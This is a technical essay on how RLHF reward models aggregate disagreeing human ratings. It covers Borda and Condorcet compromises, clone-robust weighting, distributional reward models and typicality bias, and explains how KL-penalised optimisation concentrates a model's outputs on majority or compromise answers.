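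The case for the middle answer is that broad acceptability is a reasonable aim. *Voting for Compromises* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2022) tested voting rules on 5,820 people, in electorates of 6 to 1,200. In one set-up, the voters formed three equal groups. Each of three options paid 95 units to one group, and 55 and 45 to the other two, while a fourth option paid everyone 65. The total payout was the same for all four. If everyone voted only for the option that paid them most, the equal option would get no votes, but it comes second in every group's ranking and wins under Borda, which scores options by rank. Across the experiments, the usual one-vote method often picked options that favoured a single group, while Borda systematically favoured equal payment.

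The compromise can win only if it is one of the options, though. In another set-up, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier replaced the equal option with one that paid the three groups 90, 80 and 40. This option has the largest total payout, but under honest Borda voting it loses to two of the options that favour a single group, because the group that gets 40 ranks it last. Similarly, if a language model writes only very plain and very technical answers, raters can't choose one in between.

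Raters' choices don't always show the appeal of a compromise, even when one is available. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The means are equal and the votes split evenly, although someone who cares about fairness would pick the first. The middle answer in the plain-to-technical example wins only because 30% of raters want it. If that group were removed and the rest split evenly between the ends, all three answers would tie.

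Some people who value compromise prefer a different rule to Borda. In *Condorcet Voting*, Foley and Maskin (2025) hold that a happy medium in politics is better than either of two warring extremes, but also that the majority's choice should prevail. They therefore recommend choosing the option that beats every other head to head. This rule would pick the middle answer when raters split 35–30–35 and the plain answer when 52% want it.

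An election has one result for everybody, which is a strong reason to avoid an outcome that many people can't accept. A language model can give different answers to different people, so this reason applies only to the extent that the prompt leaves unclear what the asker wants. When the prompt has no clues, an answer that few people would reject is a sensible guess. The same answer is much harder to defend when the prompt shows who is asking.

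### The answers in the comparison

In the example with ideals at 0.2 and 0.9, the majority's answer wins 60 to 40 if those two answers are the whole pool. Borda always agrees with majority vote when there are only two candidates, as Laplace noted. The result changes if the pool also includes an answer at 1.0, which is more technical than anyone wants. Everyone prefers 0.9 to the new answer, so the Borda score of 0.9 rises to 0.70, while 0.2 stays at 0.60. The minority's answer now comes first, although no rater's preferences have changed. If raters score each answer separately, adding the third answer doesn't change the mean ratings of the other two.

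Balinski and Laraki found reversals like this in nine judges' rankings at a 2001 figure skating championship. Among Weiss, Honda and Tamura alone, Weiss leads with 10 Borda points, against 9 for Honda and 8 for Tamura. When the three best-placed skaters are included, Honda leads with 15 points, against 14 each for Weiss and Tamura.

Adding a near-duplicate answer can have the same effect. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three answers, which 40% of raters rank A, B, C, 30% rank C, A, B, and 30% rank B, C, A. Raters sometimes choose against their own ranking, but they pick the higher of two neighbouring answers ten times out of eleven. A has the highest Borda score, 0.54, and B has 0.50. B beats C 64% of the time and A beats C only 45% of the time, so adding a copy of C raises B's score to 0.55 and lowers A's to 0.51.

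Procaccia and colleagues also tested this with text, having GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data scored descriptions about romance highest on average, while one trained on data with extra near-duplicates scored descriptions about art highest. They built this case to show that the problem can occur, and they don't estimate how common it is in real data. They also point out that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not divide so neatly by topic.

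Their remedy gives each answer a weight for uniqueness, equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 get weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If a near-copy is added at 0.89, it gets 0.2 and the weight of the answer at 0.9 drops to 0.105. Together they have 0.305, close to the 0.3 that the answer at 0.9 had alone, and the middle answer's weight falls only to 0.395. Each comparison counts in the training loss in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

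Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of an answer then changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount, if the copy is close enough and raters' opinions change smoothly from one answer to the next. In the Paris test, the weighted reward model gave each topic roughly the same score with and without the duplicates.

The weights depend on what developers count as similar and which answers they count as possible. For example, with answers at 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The answer at 1.0 now has little effect, and the majority's answer scores highest again, with a weighted win rate of 0.55 against 0.47 (counting an answer's comparison with itself as a half). But if the scale runs to 2, the answer at 1.0 represents everything more technical and gets more than half of the weight. The minority's answer then wins again, with 0.74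 against 0.57. In the Paris test, Procaccia and colleagues got similar results with several definitions of the possible answers, but Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee always depends on a chosen measure of distance.

The proof also assumes that raters compare every pair of answers many times, but a typical answer written by a language model appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and comparing the groups, although there could still be near-duplicates among the groups.

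## What do real ratings and reward models show where raters disagree?

A Bradley–Terry reward model should usually give two answers about the same score whether raters are evenly split over which is better or can't tell the answers apart. Measuring disagreement therefore takes a different kind of reward model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues built one and called the approach distributional preference learning. For each answer, the model predicts a spread of scores, which stands for how the score would vary with the hidden context. In one version the spread is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

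$$P(A\succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 1, A should win 76% of the time. If both are 3, A should win only 59% of the time. A second version drops the bell curve and spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores.

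Training maximises the probability of the raters' choices, as in ordinary reward modelling. The model can learn the spread because an answer that divides people loses to poor answers, and beats good ones, more often than an answer with the same mean but less spread. The spread measures disagreement between raters, not uncertainty from having too little data.

The method also gives a summary figure for a whole dataset:

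$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_y[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}_y[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}_y[\sigma^2(y)]}$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers, and hidden context accounts for the rest. In the photosynthesis example, the three mean ratings have a variance of 0.38 and the average variance between raters is 2.40, so $r^2$ is only 0.14.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Crowdworkers were instructed to choose the more helpful reply in about half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. When developers pool the two halves, the instruction each rater followed becomes hidden context. For example, a detailed answer to a dangerous request should win under the helpfulness instruction and lose under the harmlessness one.

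| Training data | $r^2$, bell curve | $r^2$, list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling lowered $r^2$ in both versions, so the method detected the known conflict without labels showing which half each comparison came from. The $r^2$ values themselves are harder to interpret. The same helpfulness data give 0.89 or 0.63 depending on the assumed shape of the spread, so the 0.89 doesn't establish that hidden context accounts for 11% of the variation in helpfulness. The conflict in this test also came from two different instructions that Anthropic wrote, whereas an underdetermined prompt leads raters with the same instructions to disagree.

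### Wide margins on disputed pairs

*Diverging Preferences* examines that second kind of disagreement in 50 disputed pairs from MultiPref and 50 from HelpSteer2. Its researchers read each pair and noted why the raters might have disagreed, often giving several reasons for one pair. Length was the most common reason, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, one model wrote 356 words on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wrote 53. An underspecified task was a reason in 20% and 22% of pairs. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into. Errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, were a reason in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect what people wanted, though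 some of it is probably noise.

The researchers then trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model by Meta. They trained one on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every rater's choice, and tested both on 500 new pairs. For each pair, they recorded the predicted chance that a rater would choose the answer the reward model scored higher. The averages on MultiPref were as follows.

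| How the raters judged the pair | Trained on majority choices | Trained on all choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Disagreed on the better answer | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The reward models were as decisive about disputed pairs as about agreed ones, but less decisive about ties. These averages can't fall below 0.5, because they always refer to the answer the model favours, and random errors in the scores push them up. The averages for ties show roughly how far such errors, along with any slight preferences, could raise them, and the averages for disputed pairs are well above that.

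Numerical ratings showed the same result, but more weakly. A model fitted by least squares to HelpSteer2's averaged scores rated the two answers 1.57 points apart on pairs where raters agreed, 1.22 on pairs where they disagreed, and 0.86 on ties.

If a reward model gave similar scores to answers that raters disagreed about, developers could find disputed pairs by looking for small gaps between scores. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen disputed pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The Bradley–Terry models got between 44% and 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Models that predict a spread did better. The original bell-curve version reached 55% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, but it predicted raters' choices on MultiPref with only 53% accuracy, compared with about 65% for an ordinary reward model.

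A revised version reached 62% and 58% with no loss of accuracy. It also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong, and it allows for raters who like both answers or dislike both. The best result on HelpSteer2, 65%, came from a model that predicts how many raters will give an answer each grade from 1 to 5. Even that model detects disagreement only weakly, so much of it is hard to predict from the text.

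Language models that act as judges also often pick a winner when raters disagree. One judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's disputed pairs and 73% of its agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it did so somewhat less often for disputed pairs (57%) than for agreed ones (65%). In a separate test on underspecified prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings of the prompt, and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant. If developers train a model on such judgements, they reward it more for covering several readings than for asking.

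### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

With four raters, a two-to-two split could be an accident. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected far more judgements per item. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 open-ended prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. They took 50 of these prompts and picked 15 dissimilar answers to each from a large pool of model outputs. Twenty-five people graded each answer from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. Twenty-five people also compared each of a set of answer pairs, which gave another 12,500 judgements. The 2,296 raters all spoke English as their first language, and nearly three quarters were American or British, so the data probably understate how much people in general would disagree.

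They disagreed a great deal anyway. On some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly from "much better" through "similar" to "much worse".

Jiang and colleagues then compared the mean human grades with the scores of six leading reward models. Over all 750 answers, the average correlation was 0.33, where 1 means the two always ranked answers in the same order and 0 means they were unrelated. Individual reward models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46. The researchers also scored each answer by how probable its wording was according to ordinary language models that hadn't been trained on ratings for this purpose. Those scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the human grades, slightly above the reward models' average.

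They expected reward models to do worse on answers of similar quality and on answers that divided raters. They tried several ways of selecting each group, and the results depend on which one is used.

| Answers compared | Reward models | Probability of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| The 40% closest in grade, from the whole pool | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The 40% closest in grade, within each prompt | 0.30 | 0.34 |
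| The 60 with the most evenly spread grades | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| The 60 with the most raters outside the largest group | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Jiang and colleagues consider the drop in correlation consistent across methods. For similar answers, the drop is clear when they select from the whole pool, but it mostly disappears when they select within each prompt, where the correlation stays between 0.28 and 0.33. For disputed answers, five of their six methods show a clear drop at this sample size and one shows almost none.

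Some drop in correlation is also expected among answers with nearly the same mean grade, simply because their grades vary so little. If a reward model's errors stayed the same size and the range of human grades halved, a correlation of 0.33 would drop to about 0.17. The same problem affects disputed answers, whose mean grades bunch in the middle because an answer can average close to 5 only if almost everyone likes it. The data therefore show that reward models predict people's grades of open-ended answers only loosely, but they are weaker evidence that disagreement itself makes the predictions worse.

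### Why don't the scores come out equal?

Real training falls short of the theory's ideal case, but the reward model's average of 0.66 on disputed pairs in *Diverging Preferences* is not far from what the votes justify. Many disputed pairs do have a favourite. If three of four raters choose A, a reward model should predict about 75% for A, and it should predict 50% only when the raters split two to two. The 0.67 on pairs where raters agreed looks too low. When trained on all choices, the reward model seems to have made moderate predictions for both kinds of pair because it couldn't tell them apart.

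Much of the confidence comes from training on the majority's choice, which raised average confidence on disputed pairs from 0.66 to 0.80 and the corresponding score gap from about 0.7 to 1.4. Developers can avoid this by training on the share of raters who chose each answer (a soft label), but few datasets have enough raters per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public ones, the largest with about 40,000 examples.

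A small number of raters also gives a poor estimate of how divided people are. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) sets out the statistics. If a share $p$ of the population prefers A and developers ask $m$ random raters, the observed share is correct on average, with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat p_m] = \frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

If a population is evenly divided between two answers, the share of sampled raters who prefer one of them has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points with one rater, 25 points with four raters and 10 points with 25 raters. Four raters split two to two 37.5% of the time and all agree 12.5% of the time. Some of the "agreed" pairs in MultiPref must therefore be pairs that people disagree about, even though the four raters didn't show it, which would make the agreed and disputed pairs look more alike than they are.

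When only one person rates each pair of answers, every pair looks unanimous, so a reward model flexible enough to fit individual pairs will give a higher score to whichever answer that person happened to choose. Many similar pairs would correct this, but prompts on unusual subjects may have few.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of the problem in a widely used open reward model. They asked three people to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each one. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. They then had a language model simulate ten judgements of each training pair, and retrained the reward model with information on how contested each pair was. The correlation rose to 0.63 for prompts with several correct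 answers and hardly changed for prompts with one. The sample is small, and the human estimates are guesses about other people's preferences, but the result fits the idea that single labels hide disagreement.

Shared parameters could help explain why a reward model trained on every rater's choice predicts preferences as confidently for disputed pairs as for agreed ones, which labels and small samples don't fully explain. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the longer answer when a prompt asks for a tutorial, but only 50% do when it asks about necklaces, and that the data contain equal numbers of both. A reward model that has learned the average effect of length, but not how it varies by prompt, will predict 65% for both, much like the 0.67 and 0.66 on MultiPref. That is too low for tutorials, and for necklaces it predicts a preference where raters are evenly split. To do better, the model would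 have to learn which prompts make people disagree about length, but with one or a few raters per pair, the training data contain little direct evidence of that.

Reward models can give similar scores to different answers when those answers are all clearly correct. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 questions with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. Most of the leading models scored in the 70s and 80s out of 100. But the test allows small preferences among correct answers, so a reward model that always scores "red" somewhat above "green" can still get full marks.

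A single score per answer also limits how well a reward model can reproduce a divided vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward models, has each one pick the better answer, and uses the split in their votes to predict the split among people. Groups of up to eight small models matched the observed splits better than any single model that always picks one winner, and most of the gain came from the first six. The models in a group also ranked answers noticeably differently, so they seem to have learned different preferences.

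### A preference for familiar wording

Raters may also agree with one another for a reason that has little to do with the quality of an answer. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met often, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a way of prompting for more varied answers, call the resulting preference for conventional text "typicality bias". They model the reward as

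$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how well the answer does its job, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under a base model, a model trained only to predict text. That probability serves as a measure of how typical the wording is. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

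To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. For each answer, they computed the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly the difference in log-probability predicted which answer people had rated more helpful.

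| Base model | Pairs | $\alpha$ | Odds multiplier per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equally correct | 0.57 | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equally correct | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 1.83 |

Among equally correct answers, one that was a standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than one that was a standard deviation less typical. The larger set has a lower $\alpha$ but a bigger effect per standard deviation, because the answers in its pairs differ more in how typical they are.

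The association is solid, with standard errors of 0.07 or less, but some of it may reflect a preference for good writing rather than a bias toward typical text. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or relevance, and a clear answer may also be more predictable to a base model.

*Verbalized Sampling* includes a broader test with the same weakness. Across four preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of cases. The test didn't adjust for quality at all, and GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets. In Infinity-Chat, more probable wording also correlated with higher human grades (0.36), again without any adjustment for quality.

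The size of the bias also depends on whether log-probability is summed over the whole answer, as in the reward formula, or averaged per token, as in the regression. Suppose two answers are each 200 tokens long and one averages 0.1 more in log-probability per token. With $\alpha = 0.57$, the regression implies that this answer scores 0.057 higher. With the same $\alpha$ in the reward formula, the lead becomes 11.4, because the difference over the whole answer is 20. For answers of this length, the estimate corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.003 in the formula.

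Zhang and colleagues show that the effect of training depends on the size of $\alpha$. Among answers with equal true reward, optimisation with penalty weight $\lambda$ raises each answer's original probability to the power $1+\alpha/\lambda$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\lambda = 0.05$, that power is 12.4 if $\alpha$ is 0.57 and about 1.06 if it is 0.003. Even with the smaller power, the probability of the more typical of the two 200-token answers roughly triples relative to the other.

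Typicality bias is a different problem from averaging ratings. If one person rated every pair, there would be no disagreement to average, but their preference for familiar phrasing would still affect the choices. A separate reward model for each user would have the same bias. Adding raters wouldn't remove it either, since people who want opposite things from an explanation of photosynthesis may all prefer familiar wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias.

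But the two effects can combine. When raters with different needs split evenly over the substance of two answers, their preferences cancel out and leave almost no gap between the answers. A modest shared preference for familiar wording can then decide which answer ranks higher. At the rate measured with Llama 3.1 on equally correct answers, an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other would get about 59% of the vote instead of 50%.

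## How does a small lead in score become almost every answer?

In the example with plain, middle and technical answers, 65% of raters choose the middle answer over either of the others. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore scores the middle answer ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, higher than the others. If the reference model gives the middle answer 30% of the time, optimising against these scores can raise that share to 44% or 99.5%, depending on the penalty weight λ.

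### The best model under the penalty

For a single prompt, the training objective is $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. To find the best model, multiply each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, then divide by the total, $Z$, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\lambda}$$

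Solving this for the score gives $r(y)=\lambda\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\lambda\log Z$. If we put that into the objective, the reference model cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training doesn't change $Z$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation and credits the result to several earlier papers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the same formula and treats the reference model as a prior belief and the scores as evidence. At λ = 0.1, the evidence counts ten times as much as at λ = 1.

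Suppose the reference model gives the plain, middle and technical answers 35%, 30% and 35% of the time. At λ = 1, the middle answer's 0.30 grows by a factor of 1.86 to 0.56, which is 44% of the new total. At λ = 0.1, the factor is 488, and the other two answers almost disappear. The table also shows a case where raters split 60–40 between two answers that the reference model gives equally often.

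| Penalty weight λ | Middle answer, three-answer example | Majority's answer, 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 99.999% | 99.97% |

For any two answers, $Z$ cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\lambda}\right)$$

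Only the ratio of the score gap to λ matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. In the MultiPref experiment, training the reward model on majority votes raised the average score gap on disputed pairs from about 0.7 to 1.4. At λ = 0.1, and with a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, that would raise the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer from about 1,100:1 to 1.2 million:1.

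The reward model averages people's judgements of each answer, and optimisation then favours the answer with the highest average rather than an average of the answers themselves. If a plain answer at 0.2 on the scale scores highest, a strongly optimised model gives that answer nearly every time, even if the raters' ideal answers average 0.48.

Each "answer" in these examples stands for a kind of answer that a model can word in many ways. If some wordings score higher than others, the best ones count most towards how often the model gives that kind of answer. Suppose the reference model explains photosynthesis with an analogy half the time. Explanations without an analogy always score 0.6, while one analogy in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0. At λ = 1, 61% of outputs have no analogy. At λ = 0.1, about 85% have one, and nearly all of those analogies score 1, even though the average analogy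 scored only 0.1 before optimisation.

### Why does a majority get more than its share?

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the formula to questions that divide people. If a share $p$ of raters prefers A to B, and these are the only two answers, the best model's odds of giving A are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

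λ is reportedly usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so optimisation raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. At λ = 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. Optimisation can also amplify preferences about choices that hardly matter to anyone. If 55% of raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, a model trained at λ = 0.05 would use that word 98% of the time.

This concentration on one or a few acceptable answers is called mode collapse. When the dominant answer is the one most raters prefer, the collapse is also called preference collapse.

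With more than two answers, one can win without a majority. Suppose each rater cares only whether an answer exactly matches what they want, and 36% want the plain answer, 30% the middle one and 34% the technical one. The plain answer's fitted score is only 0.04 higher than the technical one's. If the reference model gives the three answers 35%, 30% and 35% of the time, then at λ = 0.01 the plain answer would make up 98% of the outputs.

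Slocum and colleagues also give a formula for many answers, in which $p$ is the share of raters who rank an answer first. It assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry in which the shares of first choices determine every pairwise vote. That assumption fails when raters rank answers by how close they are to their own favourite. In the 35–30–35 example, the formula would give the middle answer 8% of the outputs at λ = 0.1, because it has the fewest first choices. It gets 99.5%, because it wins both of its pairwise contests. So optimisation can also concentrate outputs on a compromise answer that most raters wouldn't have chosen first.

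Concentration is useful when raters disagree because some of them are mistaken. If 80% of them recognise the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives it 80% of the time is worse than one that always gives it. Slocum and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's data, in which raters disagree 37% of the time and much of the disagreement may be error. They say favouring the majority then removes noise, much as a majority vote does. But the formula treats an 80–20 split over what people want the same way as one over a fact.

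### Does the penalty cause the collapse or limit it?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, as do Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. But removing the penalty would reduce variety further. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. This is true even if training explores every possible answer and the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a 51–49 split in human preferences becomes 100–0 in the model's answers.

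The more precise complaint is that the penalty does two jobs with one weight. We can split it into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures variety, and the other term rewards answers that the reference model would probably have given. Developers who want human ratings to outweigh similarity to the reference model choose a small λ, which also shrinks the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues propose weighting the two terms separately.

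*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best model still gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could produce. The probability is indeed nonzero, but in the 80–20 case a user would have to ask about a million times to see the minority's answer once.

Another common explanation is the direction in which the divergence is measured. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's own answers, so a model can match a few of the target's peaks and ignore the rest with a fairly small penalty. Forward KL averages over the target's answers and heavily penalises any that the model leaves out. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues for this reason that reverse KL causes collapse and that forward KL would be the ideal remedy.

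GX-Chen and colleagues think this intuition is mostly wrong for language models. It holds when a model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A model flexible enough to match the target will reach it with either version. What matters then is whether the target itself is varied, and at small λ it usually isn't. Using forward KL for the penalty changes the target to

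$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the 60–40 split with an even reference model, this gives the majority's answer 89% at λ = 0.1 and 99% at λ = 0.01. That is less extreme than reverse KL at the same weights, but still far from 60%. Xiao and colleagues similarly show that switching to other measures of divergence doesn't remove the bias they describe.

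The limits of real networks could still reduce the variety of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training in which every answer is either valid or invalid. Ideally, training would remove the invalid answers and keep the rest in their original proportions, but a network may be unable to represent that distribution. At small λ, training then pushes the network toward distributions it can represent that give almost only valid answers, and these may include only a few different answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

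### The reference model's leanings

At λ = 1, the trained model matched the 60–40 split exactly only because the reference model gave both answers equally often. Xiao and colleagues focus on cases where the reference model gives one answer more often than the other. If 60% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives A only 10% of the time, the best model at λ = 1 gives A 14% of the time. Better ratings wouldn't help, because the reward model in this example is already perfect. In the extreme case, if the reference model almost never gives an answer, the trained model almost never gives it either. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse too, although the answer that disappears may be the one most raters prefer.

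To test how unevenly reference models assign probability to answers, researchers had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models by Meta, write pairs of answers to the same prompts. One answer in a pair was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. The researchers suspect length is part of the reason, since each extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. This evidence probably overstates the problem for readers. A particular long answer recommending tea may be extremely improbable, but there are many ways to recommend tea, and their probabilities add up.

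A smaller λ gives the reference model less influence and the majority's preference more. In the same example, A's share rises from 14% at λ = 1 to 86% at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.156 it is 60%, which matches the share of raters who prefer A, but a prompt with different reference probabilities would need a different value, so no single λ can match the raters' preferences on every prompt.

GX-Chen and colleagues give the general rule for where the balance tips. If B scores higher but the reference model gives A more often, the two end up equally common at

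$$\lambda=\frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

This was tested on a toy model with 100 possible outputs. One group of outputs scored 1.0, and another scored 0.75 but was more common in the reference model. Under the rule, the tipping point between the two groups was λ = 0.132. As predicted, the trained model favoured the more common outputs at λ = 0.15 and the higher-scoring ones at λ = 0.10.

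In the three-answer example, the tipping point is about λ = 4, so the middle answer becomes the most common at any usual setting. If the reference model gave the middle answer only 1% of the time and the other two equally often, the tipping point would be λ = 0.16. At λ = 0.1, the middle answer would still rise from 1% to 83%.

### What if two answers score the same?

When two answers have equal scores, the exponential factor in the odds formula is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever λ is. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that weakening the penalty therefore doesn't improve the odds of a good answer that the reference model rarely gives against an equally scored one that it gives often. They consider this especially relevant to training on mathematics, where every correct answer usually gets the same reward.

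The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. They repeated ordinary training across a range of penalty weights, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Usually that was 1, which had been more common at the start. The formula explains a lean toward 1, but not why 2 disappeared, unless the original model hardly ever gave it. Something about the training process probably contributed.

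Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer such an explanation. Training samples answers from the model and makes those that score above average more probable. A common answer comes up more often in the samples, so it gets more of these boosts. They study a simplified model that picks directly from a list of answers and follows the average update exactly. If $p_i$ is the current probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is how far its score exceeds the model's current average, then

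$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

Suppose a model gives one good answer 50% of the time, another good answer 30% of the time, and a bad answer the other 20%. The good answers each score 1 and the bad one scores 0. Both good answers have an advantage of 0.2, but the more common one gets a larger boost, 0.5 × 0.2 compared with 0.3 × 0.2. When the bad answer has fallen to 1%, this equation puts the good ones at about 78% and 21%. The penalised optimum would keep them in their original 5-to-3 ratio, at about 62% and 37%.

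Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable when training maximises the average score, even if rewards are equal. But in their own equation, if the two good answers are the only ones, both advantages are zero and nothing changes apart from any random drift in sampling.

More importantly for RLHF, the theorem covers only training without a KL penalty. With one, if an answer's probability rises above its optimal level, the added penalty outweighs the gain in score, so the updates lower it again. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty works against collapse, but they say developers must tune it carefully. TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn had similarly suspected the update rule in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023), but the modified version they tried gave mixed results on larger models.

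In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a program to move through a grid with two equally rewarded end points. Thirty-five routes led to the first and seven to the second. If all the routes were equally likely, the program would reach the first end point 83% of the time. After training with a standard algorithm and a bonus for variety, it reached the first almost 100% of the time, although it had found both early on. A language model could lose answers in a similar way if one opinion has many more common wordings than another.

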